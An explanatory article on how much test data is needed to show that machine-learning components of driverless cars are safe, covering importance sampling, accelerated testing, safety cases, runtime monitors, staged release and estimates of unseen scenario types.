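Their second model marks the railway track and its surroundings in pictures taken from trains. The labels on its images covered 712 of 714 pairs, a pairwise coverage of 99.7%. But the labels included sun, rain and cloud and not fog, so the score did not account for fog. In their search for defects, Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the 1,000 test images, and the average overlap between the areas the model marked and the correct ones fell from 58% to 44%.

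The method's weak point is its third step, which accepts any case that lowers the score, even if that case could never happen. Random noise cut the railway model's overlap to about 5%. The stop-sign model missed 98% of the signs in artificial images designed to trigger unusual patterns of activity inside it. A camera on a real car may never produce such images, and Sahu and Carlan accept that engineers must check whether artificial defects can occur in operation. Their method also gives no general number of cases. The engineer derives a target for each chosen measure from the system's safety requirements and stops when every target is met.

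### Choosing 200 images out of 1,000

Hüger's method ranks recordings by risk and tests as many as the budget allows. Hüger tried it on 1,000 street images from a public driving dataset, with a budget of 200. An image received 0.23 points if a vehicle might be hiding part of a pedestrian, 0.19 for darkness, 0.15 for a small or distant pedestrian, and less for glare, crowds and blur. The detector missed at least one pedestrian in 98.5% of the 200 highest-scoring images, compared with 34% of 200 random images.

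The comparison overstates the method's advantage. Only 366 of the 1,000 images had any points, and Hüger counted a miss only if it occurred in one of those. Random selection could therefore be expected to reach 37% at most, even if the detector missed somebody in every image. The small, general-purpose detector came close to doing so, missing 95.5% of all pedestrians in the random images and 87.3% in the chosen ones. The chosen images contained more pedestrians, but each was no harder to detect on average.

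Hüger also used the detector's own output to find images with small or partly hidden pedestrians. If the detector missed every pedestrian in an image, the image received no points for pedestrians, even though a safety engineer would especially want to see it. Hüger acknowledges this overlap and warns against reading the results as estimates of the detector's robustness.

Only two of the 1,000 images were dark enough to count as night scenes, and the method selected both. A team that wants evidence about pedestrians on unlit roads has to collect or simulate night scenes, because a better ranking of daytime images can't provide that evidence.

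### Importance sampling

A dataset of hard cases usually makes a model look worse than it would be in ordinary use. Statisticians correct for this with *importance sampling*. The tester draws dangerous cases more often than they really occur, keeps track of how much more often, and gives each failure a correspondingly smaller weight:

weight = probability of the case in real use / probability of the case in the test

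estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of all failures / number of runs

Suppose a sharp cut-in occurs once in every 10,000 encounters on the road but once in every ten in the test. A test failure during such a cut-in then counts as one-thousandth of a failure.

The saving can be very large. If a car fails in a fraction *p* of encounters and the tester runs *n* of them without any oversampling, the typical relative error of the estimate is

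√((1 − *p*) / (*pn*))

as follows from a formula in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O’Kelly and colleagues, 2020). For a failure chance of one in a million and an error of 10%, *n* is about 100 million. The car fails about 100 times in those runs. (The rule of three gives only 3 million, but those runs merely show that the rate is no higher than one in a million.)

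Suppose the tester can make failures occur once in 100 runs, and that every failure has the same weight, 1/10,000. Replacing *p* with 0.01 gives 9,900 runs, with about 99 failures. The estimated failure rate is 99 × 1/10,000 ÷ 9,900, or one in a million, which is the true rate. This test needs about one ten-thousandth as many runs as ordinary testing for the same precision. For a 10% margin at 95% confidence, both tests would need about four times as many runs.

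To get equal weights, however, the tester must already know roughly where the failures are. Suppose that, per million encounters, 0.6 failures happen in cut-ins and 0.4 involve wheelchair users at night, but the test never includes a wheelchair user. The estimate then settles at 0.6 per million instead of the true 1 per million. More runs narrow the margin of error around this wrong number, and the tester can't detect the mistake from the results. To rule this out, the test must have some chance of drawing every case that can both occur in reality and lead to a crash, as Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) state in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*.

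A tiny chance meets that condition but hardly helps. If the wheelchair failure turns up once in 10 million test runs, a test of 9,900 runs has about one chance in 1,000 of including it. If the test did include it, that one failure would have a weight of 4 and raise the estimate to about 400 times the true rate. The statistician Art Owen warns in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018) that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give an estimate with infinite variance.

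An error in the operational profile also distorts the estimate. If sharp cut-ins are twice as common as the tester assumed, the estimated rate of cut-in failures is half the true rate, and extra runs don't correct the error.

### Accelerated tests of driving systems

*Accelerated testing* uses importance sampling or related methods to measure rare failures in fewer runs. A method published by Sinha and colleagues in 2020 moves from ordinary situations to failures in stages, each more dangerous than the last. It estimates how much rarer each stage is than the one before and multiplies the results. For example, six successive chances of one in ten multiply to one in a million. In theory, when failures become ten times rarer, from one in 100,000 to one in a million, the method needs about 44% more computation, whereas ordinary sampling needs ten times as much.

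Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same number of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the problem. One problem was a simulated rocket that missed its landing pad about 23 times in a million. Ordinary sampling's estimates of that rate were typically off by about 105% of the true value, and the new method's by about 10%. Another problem compared two programs that drive a simulated racing car. Their average scores were almost equal, at 903 and 899, but one performed disastrously about 25 times in a million and the other about 10 times. The new method could detect this difference, but ordinary sampling couldn't.

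Acceleration doesn't always help. When Sinha and colleagues slightly varied the starting speed of a simple simulated car, the starting conditions that led to failure formed a very irregular region. An older accelerated method and a simplified version of their own method were then less accurate than ordinary sampling. They also assume that the frequency of every situation is known, so all failures lie inside the simulated world by definition. They warn that a gap between that world and the real one could lead to overconfidence.

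Busy traffic makes importance sampling harder. A drive involves many decisions by many drivers, and its weight is the product of the ratios for all those decisions. If a test makes each of 100 decisions 10% more or less likely, the drive's weight could be anywhere from about 0.00007 to about 38,000. With weights that uneven, a few drives dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng note that many methods therefore handle only short scenes with few vehicles.

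Feng and colleagues reduced this problem by changing very few of the simulated drivers' decisions. They trained the drivers by trial and error to choose when to do something dangerous, such as cutting in sharply. Most drivers behaved normally most of the time, so most of the ratios stayed at 1. On a simulated two-lane motorway, the method needed about 91,000 drives of 400 metres to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, while ordinary simulation needed 190 million.

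Feng and colleagues checked their crash rate estimate by also running 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic, where the tested car crashed about 0.16 times per million drives. In the dangerous traffic it crashed 3,210 times per million, about 20,000 times as often, but after weighting, the two estimates agreed within the margin of error. The team then tested a real car surrounded by virtual traffic on two test tracks. Estimating the crash rate took 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, while it would have taken more than 20 million runs on each in ordinary traffic.

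One variant of the training gave a crash rate that was too low. Feng and colleagues could recognise the error because they had the ordinary simulation's result. A tester who uses acceleration because ordinary runs are impractical has no such result to compare with.

### The behavioural safety assessment of October 2026

Several of the same researchers have since proposed a complete assessment that an independent tester could carry out on any driverless car. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its two tests. One resembles a human driving test and covers basic skills, such as responding when another vehicle cuts in. The other places the car in dangerous simulated traffic and uses importance sampling to estimate its crash rate.

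In the skills test, the researchers grade each case by how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision, compared with what human drivers do. They leave out trivial and impossible cases and choose more of the difficult ones. They then use a formula to calculate the smallest number of cases needed for a chosen level of confidence. The formula is based on the assumption that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, and that the harder the case, the closer another must be to count as similar. In their worked example, Liu and colleagues make the stronger assumption that a car that passes one case will pass all similar ones. Their 95% confidence therefore depends on an assumption about how evenly the software behaves, unlike the confidence in the rule of three.

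*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. The skills test had 14 parts of 33 to 99 cases each, 783 in all, and the researchers ran every case three times. Autoware failed a part if it had a single collision, and it passed six parts. It never hit a pedestrian at a marked crossing, but it hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs away from crossings.

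For the second test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town in dangerous traffic. Its estimated crash rate in normal traffic was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times that of human drivers. During the laps, the car also got stuck in a roundabout, but only when another vehicle was in one particular position relative to it, a fault the developers then fixed. The car coped with very similar encounters, which is a reason to doubt the formula for the skills test.

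Autoware crashed so often that it was an easy test of the accelerated method. At three crashes per 1,000 miles, ordinary simulation would have needed about 33,000 miles to estimate the crash rate with a typical error of 10%. For a car as safe as a human driver, it would need about 33 million miles, so the method would save far more simulated driving.

The assessment also did not test Autoware's perception. The researchers gave Autoware the exact position of every object instead of camera images, and its operating conditions included only daytime. The result therefore concerns the car's decisions, and Autoware could well do even worse if it had to detect pedestrians itself on an unlit road.

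Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla on a real track, with a dummy car and a dummy child. The Tesla passed all ten cases. They present this only as a demonstration that the method works outside a simulator, and ten cases are too few to show much more. A car that fails a quarter of such cases would still pass all ten about one time in 18.

### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems by E. Adams, who found that more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average. Repairing a hundred such faults prevents one failure in 50 years, while repairing a single fault that appears every five years prevents ten. A search for unusual cases may find many of the rare faults but miss one that causes failures far more often.

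This concern is relevant to driving. Liu and colleagues cite a study that found more than 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, and they included the skills test partly for that reason.

Zhao and colleagues use a simple model to compare two ways of finding faults. In *mile-based* testing, the car meets scenarios at random, as often as they occur on the road. In *scenario-based* testing, engineers divide the scenarios into types and decide how many of each to run. The car has one fault, which causes a failure in a fraction *q* of real scenarios. If a test exposes the fault, engineers repair it completely. After *t* random scenarios, the expected failure rate is

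*q*(1 − *q*)ᵗ

because the fault survives only if none of the scenarios exposes it. If engineers choose the scenarios, and each has a chance *d* of exposing the fault, the expected rate is *q*(1 − *d*)ᵗ. Choosing is therefore better if *d* is larger than *q*, which means that the chosen scenarios expose the fault more often than ordinary driving does.

That sounds easy to achieve, but the result changes when the fault affects only one type of scenario and the engineers don't know which. Suppose they have 50 types and run 100 scenarios of each, 5,000 in total, and that the fault causes a failure in 2% of scenarios of its own type. The chance that they miss it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, whichever type it affects. For random testing, the chance depends on how common the type is:

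| Share of real driving | Failure rate before testing | Expected rate after random testing | Expected rate after testing every type equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 per million | 18 per million | 3 per million |
| 20% | 4,000 per million | almost 0 | 530 per million |

Random testing usually misses the rare fault because it includes only about five scenarios of that type. It almost certainly finds the common fault, since about 1,000 of its scenarios are of the affected type. With 50 types, the two methods do equally well when the affected type makes up about one-fiftieth of real driving. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better.

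The common fault matters much more here. Missing it 13% of the time leaves an expected 530 failures per million, while the rare fault causes only 20 per million even if nobody ever finds it. A team that gives every type the same number of tests should therefore add some random driving.

The model leaves out some advantages of choosing scenarios. It gives both methods the same number of scenarios, although simulating one costs much less than driving until one occurs. It also treats all failures as equally serious. The engineers were right to look for the rare fault if it kills pedestrians and the common one dents bumpers.

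### Whether simulated cases count as real ones

Most of these methods depend on simulated or artificially altered cases. This matters little for finding faults, because engineers can check on a real car whether a fault exists. It is harder to justify counting 300,000 simulated night-time pedestrians as real ones when deciding whether to release a car. Sahu and Carlan leave open whether synthetic test data may be used at all, and the UN's new regulation on driverless vehicles requires manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible.

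*Simulation fidelity* is the degree to which simulated data match reality. Researchers may compare individual images, the model's outputs on real and simulated inputs, or whole datasets. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing failure rates, because safety decisions depend on them. A simulator passes their test if, at a chosen confidence level, the failure rate estimated from simulated data differs from the rate estimated from real data by less than a chosen tolerance.

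In their illustration, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones, or 2.25%. To pass, the simulator needs at least 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points. The confidence is only 83%, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises it to 91%, still too low. After the engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9%, and just passes.

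They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and find a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. That interval applies only to the simulator, however. The 500 real scenarios are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1.8% to 5%, and more simulation can't narrow that range. Even if the simulated and real rates are equal, the failures may differ, for instance if the simulated car has trouble with rain and the real one with glare. Zhao and colleagues add that missing a real failure should count as a worse error than simulating a false one, because a false failure is a nuisance but a missed one may lead to deaths.

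Liu and colleagues checked their simulated town in a similar way. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. The researchers had adjusted how often the simulated drivers make mistakes until the crashes matched real statistics, so the close match is less impressive than it looks. It is evidence that the traffic is about as dangerous as it should be, but it doesn't show how a camera would see that traffic. Liu and colleagues name sensor inputs and human behaviour as the two main gaps between simulation and reality.

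Checks of this kind work worst for the rare failures that matter most. If a car fails in one critical situation in 100,000, a sample of 500 real situations will almost certainly contain no failures, and a simulator in which the car never fails would match it perfectly. Showing from real outcomes alone that the failure rate is that low would take the 300,000 real cases that the simulation was supposed to replace. Zhao and colleagues therefore want to combine the comparison with evidence about the quality of the simulator's physics and development, but leave the method to future work.

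## The view that no dataset is enough by itself

Many safety engineers think that calculating how many cases are needed, covering the variety of situations and searching for hard cases all have the same limit. A failure that can kill must be extremely rare, and no practical number of test cases can show that it is. Fixing the faults that testing finds may also barely reduce the risk. These engineers still want test data, but only as one part of a safety argument that also depends on the system's design and how it is introduced into service.

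### Failure rates too low to test

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, made this argument about flight software in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the software fails on average once in ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure is too few for a good estimate.

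The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a similar aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much a spotless record is worth. If a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, and the assessor had no opinion about it beforehand, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

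*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If an assessor starts with no opinion about a program, and it then runs for some time without failure, it has an even chance of running as long again without failure, but only one chance in eleven of running another ten times as long. The assessor must therefore observe a billion failure-free hours before the program has an even chance of completing a billion more. Methods such as conservative Bayesian inference let an assessor start with a favourable opinion. But an assessor who expects a million failure-free hours after a test of only 1,000 hours must have expected nearly that many before the test.

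Extrapolating from repairs made during testing suggests that meeting the aviation limit this way would take far too long. Butler and Finelli did this with published data on six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair but on only 0.08% after the sixth. On the trend they fitted, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter, so 23 repairs would be enough to meet the limit. However, finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Even for the quickest of the six programs, finding the last fault would take 45,000 years.

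Littlewood and Strigini saw the same slowdown in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find, and repairing them improves reliability less.

Faster computers can shorten testing for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that a computer running ten inputs a second would need 1.3 years to test a system that receives one input a day. A flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second in normal use, so the same computer would save no time. Littlewood and Strigini later accepted, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They added that the main doubt is then whether the test set-up is trustworthy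 and recognises every failure.

Driverless cars are a borderline case for this argument. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for rates below one failure in ten million hours, a rate that is also the European Union's indicative limit for deaths. A developer can hardly drive the necessary 30 million hours before release, but 5,000 robotaxis working twelve hours a day would drive them in 500 days.

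The argument is weaker where people often fail. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, in which a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk. Testing can also readily show whether a model meets a target of finding 85% of patients with an eye disease. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini rejected a claim other writers had attributed to them, that one numerical limit applies to all software.

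### A billion miles and 100,000 surprises

Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, makes a different argument in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). He starts with a car that should have at most one critical mishap in 100 million miles. Testing takes three to ten times that distance. The upper limit, a billion miles, is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

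Suppose the car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, or about 1,000 times during the test. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, each turns up about ten times, and with luck the developers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurs once in 100 billion miles and has only a 1% chance of turning up during the test. The developers see about 1,000 kinds, mostly once each. After they fix all of these, 99% of the risk remains, and the average distance between surprises has grown from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

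With *N* equally common kinds and *n* surprises met during the test, the expected share of the risk that remains after perfect repairs is e^(−*n*/*N*). For a billion miles and 1,000 surprises, this gives:

| Kinds of surprise | Kinds seen during the test | Distance between surprises after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | practically all | probably no surprises left |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.7 million miles |
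| 10,000 | 10% | 1.1 million miles |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1.01 million miles |

The developers collect about 1,000 critical situations in every row. In the last row, they would have to drive about 69 billion miles to double the distance between surprises.

The heavy tail makes the failure rate hard to reduce, but not hard to measure. A statistician who knew nothing about kinds of surprise would estimate a rate of one per million miles equally well in all four rows, to within about 6%. Koopman's argument therefore doesn't refute the rule of three. Koopman aims it at developers who expect to reach a low failure rate by driving and fixing each failure that occurs, an approach that *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a 2018 summary of the argument, calls simplistic.

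Koopman made up the numbers for illustration, and the slide that introduces the heavy tail has a question mark in its title. In real traffic some kinds of surprise are more common than others, so the first repairs would help more than they do in the last row. One repair might also generalize to kinds of surprise the model has not encountered.

But a repair may not work at all. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. Developers also can't rely on rerunning the same simulation until the car passes. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out that this removes only the faults that the simulation can detect.

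Many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, a self-driving car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and then drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any large driving dataset contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may have too few examples of these two situations for a model to learn the difference.

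Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and adds that every mistake is by definition an edge case unless the equipment is defective. This goes too far, because no observation could then count against the claim that gaps in the data cause the mistakes. The heavy-tail argument works without this definition, since it requires only that there are very many rare kinds of surprise. Koopman asks developers to catch only enough of these surprises to make the remaining risk acceptable, and thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

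### Data as one strand of a safety case

People who hold this view ask for a safety case rather than a required number of critical situations. Koopman (2024) calls a system acceptably safe if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints.

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the machine learning part of a safety case. Developers first define what the model contributes to the safety of the whole system, and then set its safety requirements. In the next four stages, they justify the data, the training, the independent testing and the installation in the system. Each stage ends with an argument backed by documents, and the whole process produces 34 documents. Borg and colleagues followed the method for SMIRK, their simulated braking system.

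They wrote 20 requirements for the data, which had to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. They adapted most of these from an earlier pedestrian project, but replaced the word "sufficient" with more specific wording. For example, the images had to include all distances from 10 to 100 metres and every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. Reviewers from the partner organisations read the specification separately, compared their objections at a meeting and later checked the corrections. Software checked the distances, the pedestrians' positions in the picture and the colours, which would reveal night images that didn't belong in the dataset.

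Borg and colleagues also compared the people in their images with Swedish accident statistics. Men made up 50% of SMIRK's pedestrians and 57% of those in fatal accidents. Women made up 37.5% of SMIRK's pedestrians and 31% of those in fatal accidents. The team had raised women's share in SMIRK to avoid a bias against them. Children made up 12.5%, against 12% for everyone under 20 in the accident statistics.

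This is a careful justification, but it only shows that the data match a description of the operating conditions. The team did not derive the number of scenarios, 4,928, from a tolerated failure rate, and every child in the dataset is the same animated boy. The team took the required accuracy of 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked that it worked in the simulator. Because the safety case documents these choices, an assessor can at least challenge them, which is harder with only a number of images. But someone also has to take responsibility for the safety case, and the companies in the project were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what.

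Littlewood and Strigini doubt that the other strands of evidence add much. If all *n* products built with a company's development method have succeeded, an assessor with no earlier opinion should put the probability that the next one succeeds at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. Adding a long failure-free test to that record raises confidence, but not dramatically.

IEC 61508, a general safety standard for industry, recommends stricter practices for more critical software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that, according to the standard, ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that the standard's users still didn't agree on what a developer who follows it can justifiably claim. They want safety cases to express confidence as a probability. Some engineers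 they respect object that assigning probabilities to design faults encourages self-delusion.

### Back-up channels

Another approach is to combine several systems so that none of them has to be extremely reliable. As with the camera and radar discussed earlier, the full benefit depends on the systems failing independently.

In software, experiments have contradicted the assumption that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe one by Knight and Leveson, who tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independent failures would produce. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so a second version is more likely to fail on an input that made the first one fail. For example, a person in dark clothing on an unlit road is hard for any camera-based model to detect, whoever built it.

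Testing can easily miss such a connection. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, a test that lasts 100 years will still most likely contain no joint failures. Back-ups are still useful. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that different versions together are somewhat more reliable than one.

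Koopman recommends pairing a machine learning "doer", which drives the car, with a much simpler "checker", written as conventional software, which steps in when the car is about to leave a region known to be safe. The checker is entirely responsible for safety, so developers have to prove much less about the doer. Salako and Muhammad describe a version with a fallback that takes over when the checker rejects the doer's plan. Johnson and Butler argue more generally in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse a system's reliability only if they have designed it for that purpose, with few interacting parts.

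A checker may be simple enough to have no faults. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that it has none, and the doer fails once in 10,000 demands. If the doer is no more likely to fail when the checker is faulty, the two fail together at most once in a million demands.

This works well for enforcing a speed limit. But to protect a pedestrian, the checker must know where the pedestrian is, and the car needs machine learning to find that out. In Koopman's 2018 diagram of a self-driving system, the machine learning part has three question marks where the other parts have a method of validation.

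### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

If engineers can't list every surprise in advance, perhaps the car could detect one when it occurs. SMIRK has a runtime monitor for this purpose, a second neural network that compresses the part of the picture around a detected pedestrian to about 3% of its size and then tries to reconstruct it. The network reconstructs images well only if they resemble its training data. When the reconstruction error is too large, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and doesn't brake for it.

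Borg and colleagues added the monitor to stop the car from braking for objects such as traffic cones. In the final check, the detector alone produced 330 false detections within 80 metres, about twice as many as the requirements allowed. The monitor reduced that number to 23.

But the monitor also rejected real people. Within 50 metres, it raised the share of images in which SMIRK missed the pedestrian from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the permitted 7%. Over all distances, it caused 2,762 additional misses, 92% of which involved the only man in the test set, a construction worker. The training images showed three people in casual and business clothes, so the monitor probably rejected him because his work clothes differed from theirs. SMIRK still braked in all eight full simulations with the worker in the car's path, four scripted and four with slightly varied values.

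The monitor's own training data had gaps too. The team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away because it was so unreliable at that range, which they blamed on a shortage of close-up training images. They had first tried giving it the whole image, which looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog but not an odd object on the road. A monitor of this type might also miss the road worker with the stop sign, because each part of the scene is familiar.

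The car also needs a safe response to an alarm. SMIRK can leave the braking to the driver, but a driverless car has none, so robotaxi companies use remote assistants instead. Koopman considers these assistants essential for now but points out that the car must detect when it needs help. Machine learning models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, a problem nobody has fully solved. An assistant may need tens of seconds to understand the scene, while a car travelling at 60 km/h reaches a pedestrian 40 metres ahead in 2.4 seconds. Remote help is therefore more useful at a confusing junction, where the car can stop and wait.

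### Staged release

Developers can also limit the harm from unforeseen failures by starting with a few vehicles and adding more after each safe period. Salako and Muhammad cite a method by Bishop and colleagues, called confidence bootstrapping, which sizes each stage using a cautious prediction of how long the fleet will continue without failure.

Suppose a fleet has driven 10 million miles without a serious failure, and the company wants a 95% chance of completing the next stage without one. If there is no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula limits that stage to about 530,000 miles, or 5.3% of the distance so far. After 14 such stages, the total distance has roughly doubled, but the chance of a serious failure somewhere along the way is about one-half. Expanding in stages lets the company stop after the first failure, before the fleet grows much larger, but it doesn't make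 the car safer. Strong evidence from before the release would justify larger stages.

The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. Companies usually grow by entering new cities, where their cars encounter unfamiliar situations, so a safe year in one city is weaker evidence that the cars will be safe in another.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that society could set looser requirements for some systems when they first enter service. They thought this should be an open political decision about acceptable risk, because technical evidence can't settle it.

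### Whether this only moves the question

Critics can reply that monitors and back-ups must be tested too, which again raises the question of how many test cases are enough. Suppose a car is allowed to miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000. If its detector misses one in 1,000, a monitor must catch 99% of those misses. By the rule of three, to show this at 95% confidence, engineers must test the monitor on 300 misses and it must catch them all. Collecting 300 misses takes 300,000 pedestrians, as many as a direct test of the whole system would need.

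Engineers can avoid that by producing the misses on purpose, for instance with artificial fog or darkness. They then have to show that the monitor handles artificial misses as it would real ones. They already have the same problem with simulated test data.

A back-up can be much easier to test than the model it protects. A checker that compares the car's speed with a limit has few inputs, and engineers can analyse its program line by line. According to Littlewood and Strigini, under British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s, plant designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Showing that rate takes about 30,000 failure-free demands, which is feasible, and separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. Driving more slowly on unlit roads could similarly reduce what the detector has to achieve.

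This reply doesn't work for a monitor that is itself a neural network, like SMIRK's. In the final check, SMIRK's monitor rejected every geometric shape, but shapes appeared in only 40 runs. Even if those runs were independent, they would show only that the monitor lets through fewer than about 7% of such objects. The only shapes tested were cubes and pyramids.

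## Can anyone measure what a dataset lacks?

Even a perfect coverage score does not measure how much the list itself is missing. De Gelder and colleagues therefore distinguish coverage from completeness, which requires the data to contain all relevant details of the operating conditions. According to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), "completeness guarantees cannot be given", even when engineers use systematic methods to find scenarios.

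Some statisticians and engineers try to estimate a dataset's *unseen mass*, the probability that the next situation a car meets is of a type absent from the dataset. They do this without knowing what the missing types are. If they succeed, a team can stop collecting data once the unseen mass is small enough. Otherwise, as Sifakis argues, a coverage score supports claims only about the types on its list.

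### Waiting for a type that nobody has seen

Hauer and colleagues treat the question as a *coupon collector's problem*, the problem of how many random draws it takes to collect every item in a set. A team counts how often each known situation type occurs in its recordings. It then adds an imaginary type with a chosen probability *p* and scales the other probabilities down so that they all sum to 1. A computer draws situations at random until every type has turned up, including the imaginary one, and repeats this many times. The team finds the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the repetitions. If it has recorded more situations than that and found no new type, Hauer and colleagues conclude that no undiscovered type has a probability of *p* or higher.

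They tried the method on four sets of types. Three were invented, and the fourth, with six types of city traffic, came from American driving data. At 95%, the required numbers of situations were:

| Set of types | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.0001 | *p* = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 15 types | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Motorway, 45 types | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| City, 6 types | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
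| City, 30 types | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |

Most of these numbers are close to 3/*p*, the rule of three again. The common types turn up early, so the length of the simulation essentially depends on when a single event of probability *p* occurs. Two motorway results are about 11% higher than 3/*p*. They would fit a *p* of 0.000009, so a rounding error may be the cause.

The 46,007 is so high because 15 of the 30 city types are very rare, with probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005, and most of the simulation is spent waiting for them to appear. But the team already has recordings of these types. To rule out one particular missing type with a probability of 0.001, the team needs about 3,000 situations here too.

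The choice of *p* depends on how much harm a missing type could do. Suppose the model is allowed to fail in at most one in 100,000 critical situations, and would fail every time in the missing type. Then *p* has to be one in 100,000, and the team needs 300,000 critical situations, as many as a direct test of the model would need. But the team only has to record and classify them, so it doesn't have to start again after each software update.

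The 95% applies to each type separately, so if traffic contains 100 types that each make up one situation in 10,000, a dataset of 30,000 situations will probably lack about five of them. Hauer and colleagues also warn that a team can't use the method to work out where to look for missing types. More driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the situations that occur in the mountains.

### One set of recordings, three answers

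In the experiments by Hauer and colleagues, the number of known types didn't seem to matter. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, came to the opposite conclusion with real data. The team, from a technical university in Ingolstadt and the carmaker Audi, took 9,841 three-second scenes from drone recordings of German motorways. A neural network sorted the scenes into 64, 128 or 253 types, and the researchers calculated the required number of scenes for each version:

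| Number of types | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.0001 | *p* = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The 9,841 scenes are more than enough to rule out another type with a probability of 0.001 when there are 64 types, but only a third of what the method requires when there are 128. A single type that occurs in only one scene would explain the increase in the number required. Its estimated probability is 1 in 9,841, so the simulation needs about 29,500 draws to have a 95% chance of including it. The method therefore rejects any dataset in which some type occurs only once or twice, whatever *p* the team chooses. The number of types stops mattering only when the imaginary type is much rarer than all the known ones, as in the last column.

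Roßberg and colleagues call their numbers approximations because they ran 100,000 simulations, while their formula required trillions. It is more serious that they balanced the scenes so that staying in lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common, unlike on a real motorway, and that their network assigns every scene to the nearest existing type. The network would put a scene with a car driving the wrong way into the type it most resembled, so the scene wouldn't be counted as new.

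The researchers also had no measure for choosing the right number of types. With more types, the scenes within each became more alike, but the network didn't get better at predicting whether a car would change lanes.

### Counting the types seen once

Types that occur only once are a warning that there are others the team has just missed. The statistician I. J. Good turned this warning into a formula in 1953, and the method carries Alan Turing's name as well as his. Imagine removing one situation from the dataset and checking whether its type still occurs in the rest. If it doesn't, that situation would have surprised a team that had only the rest. After doing this for every situation in turn, the number of surprises equals the number of types that occur exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* is therefore

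unseen mass ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of situations

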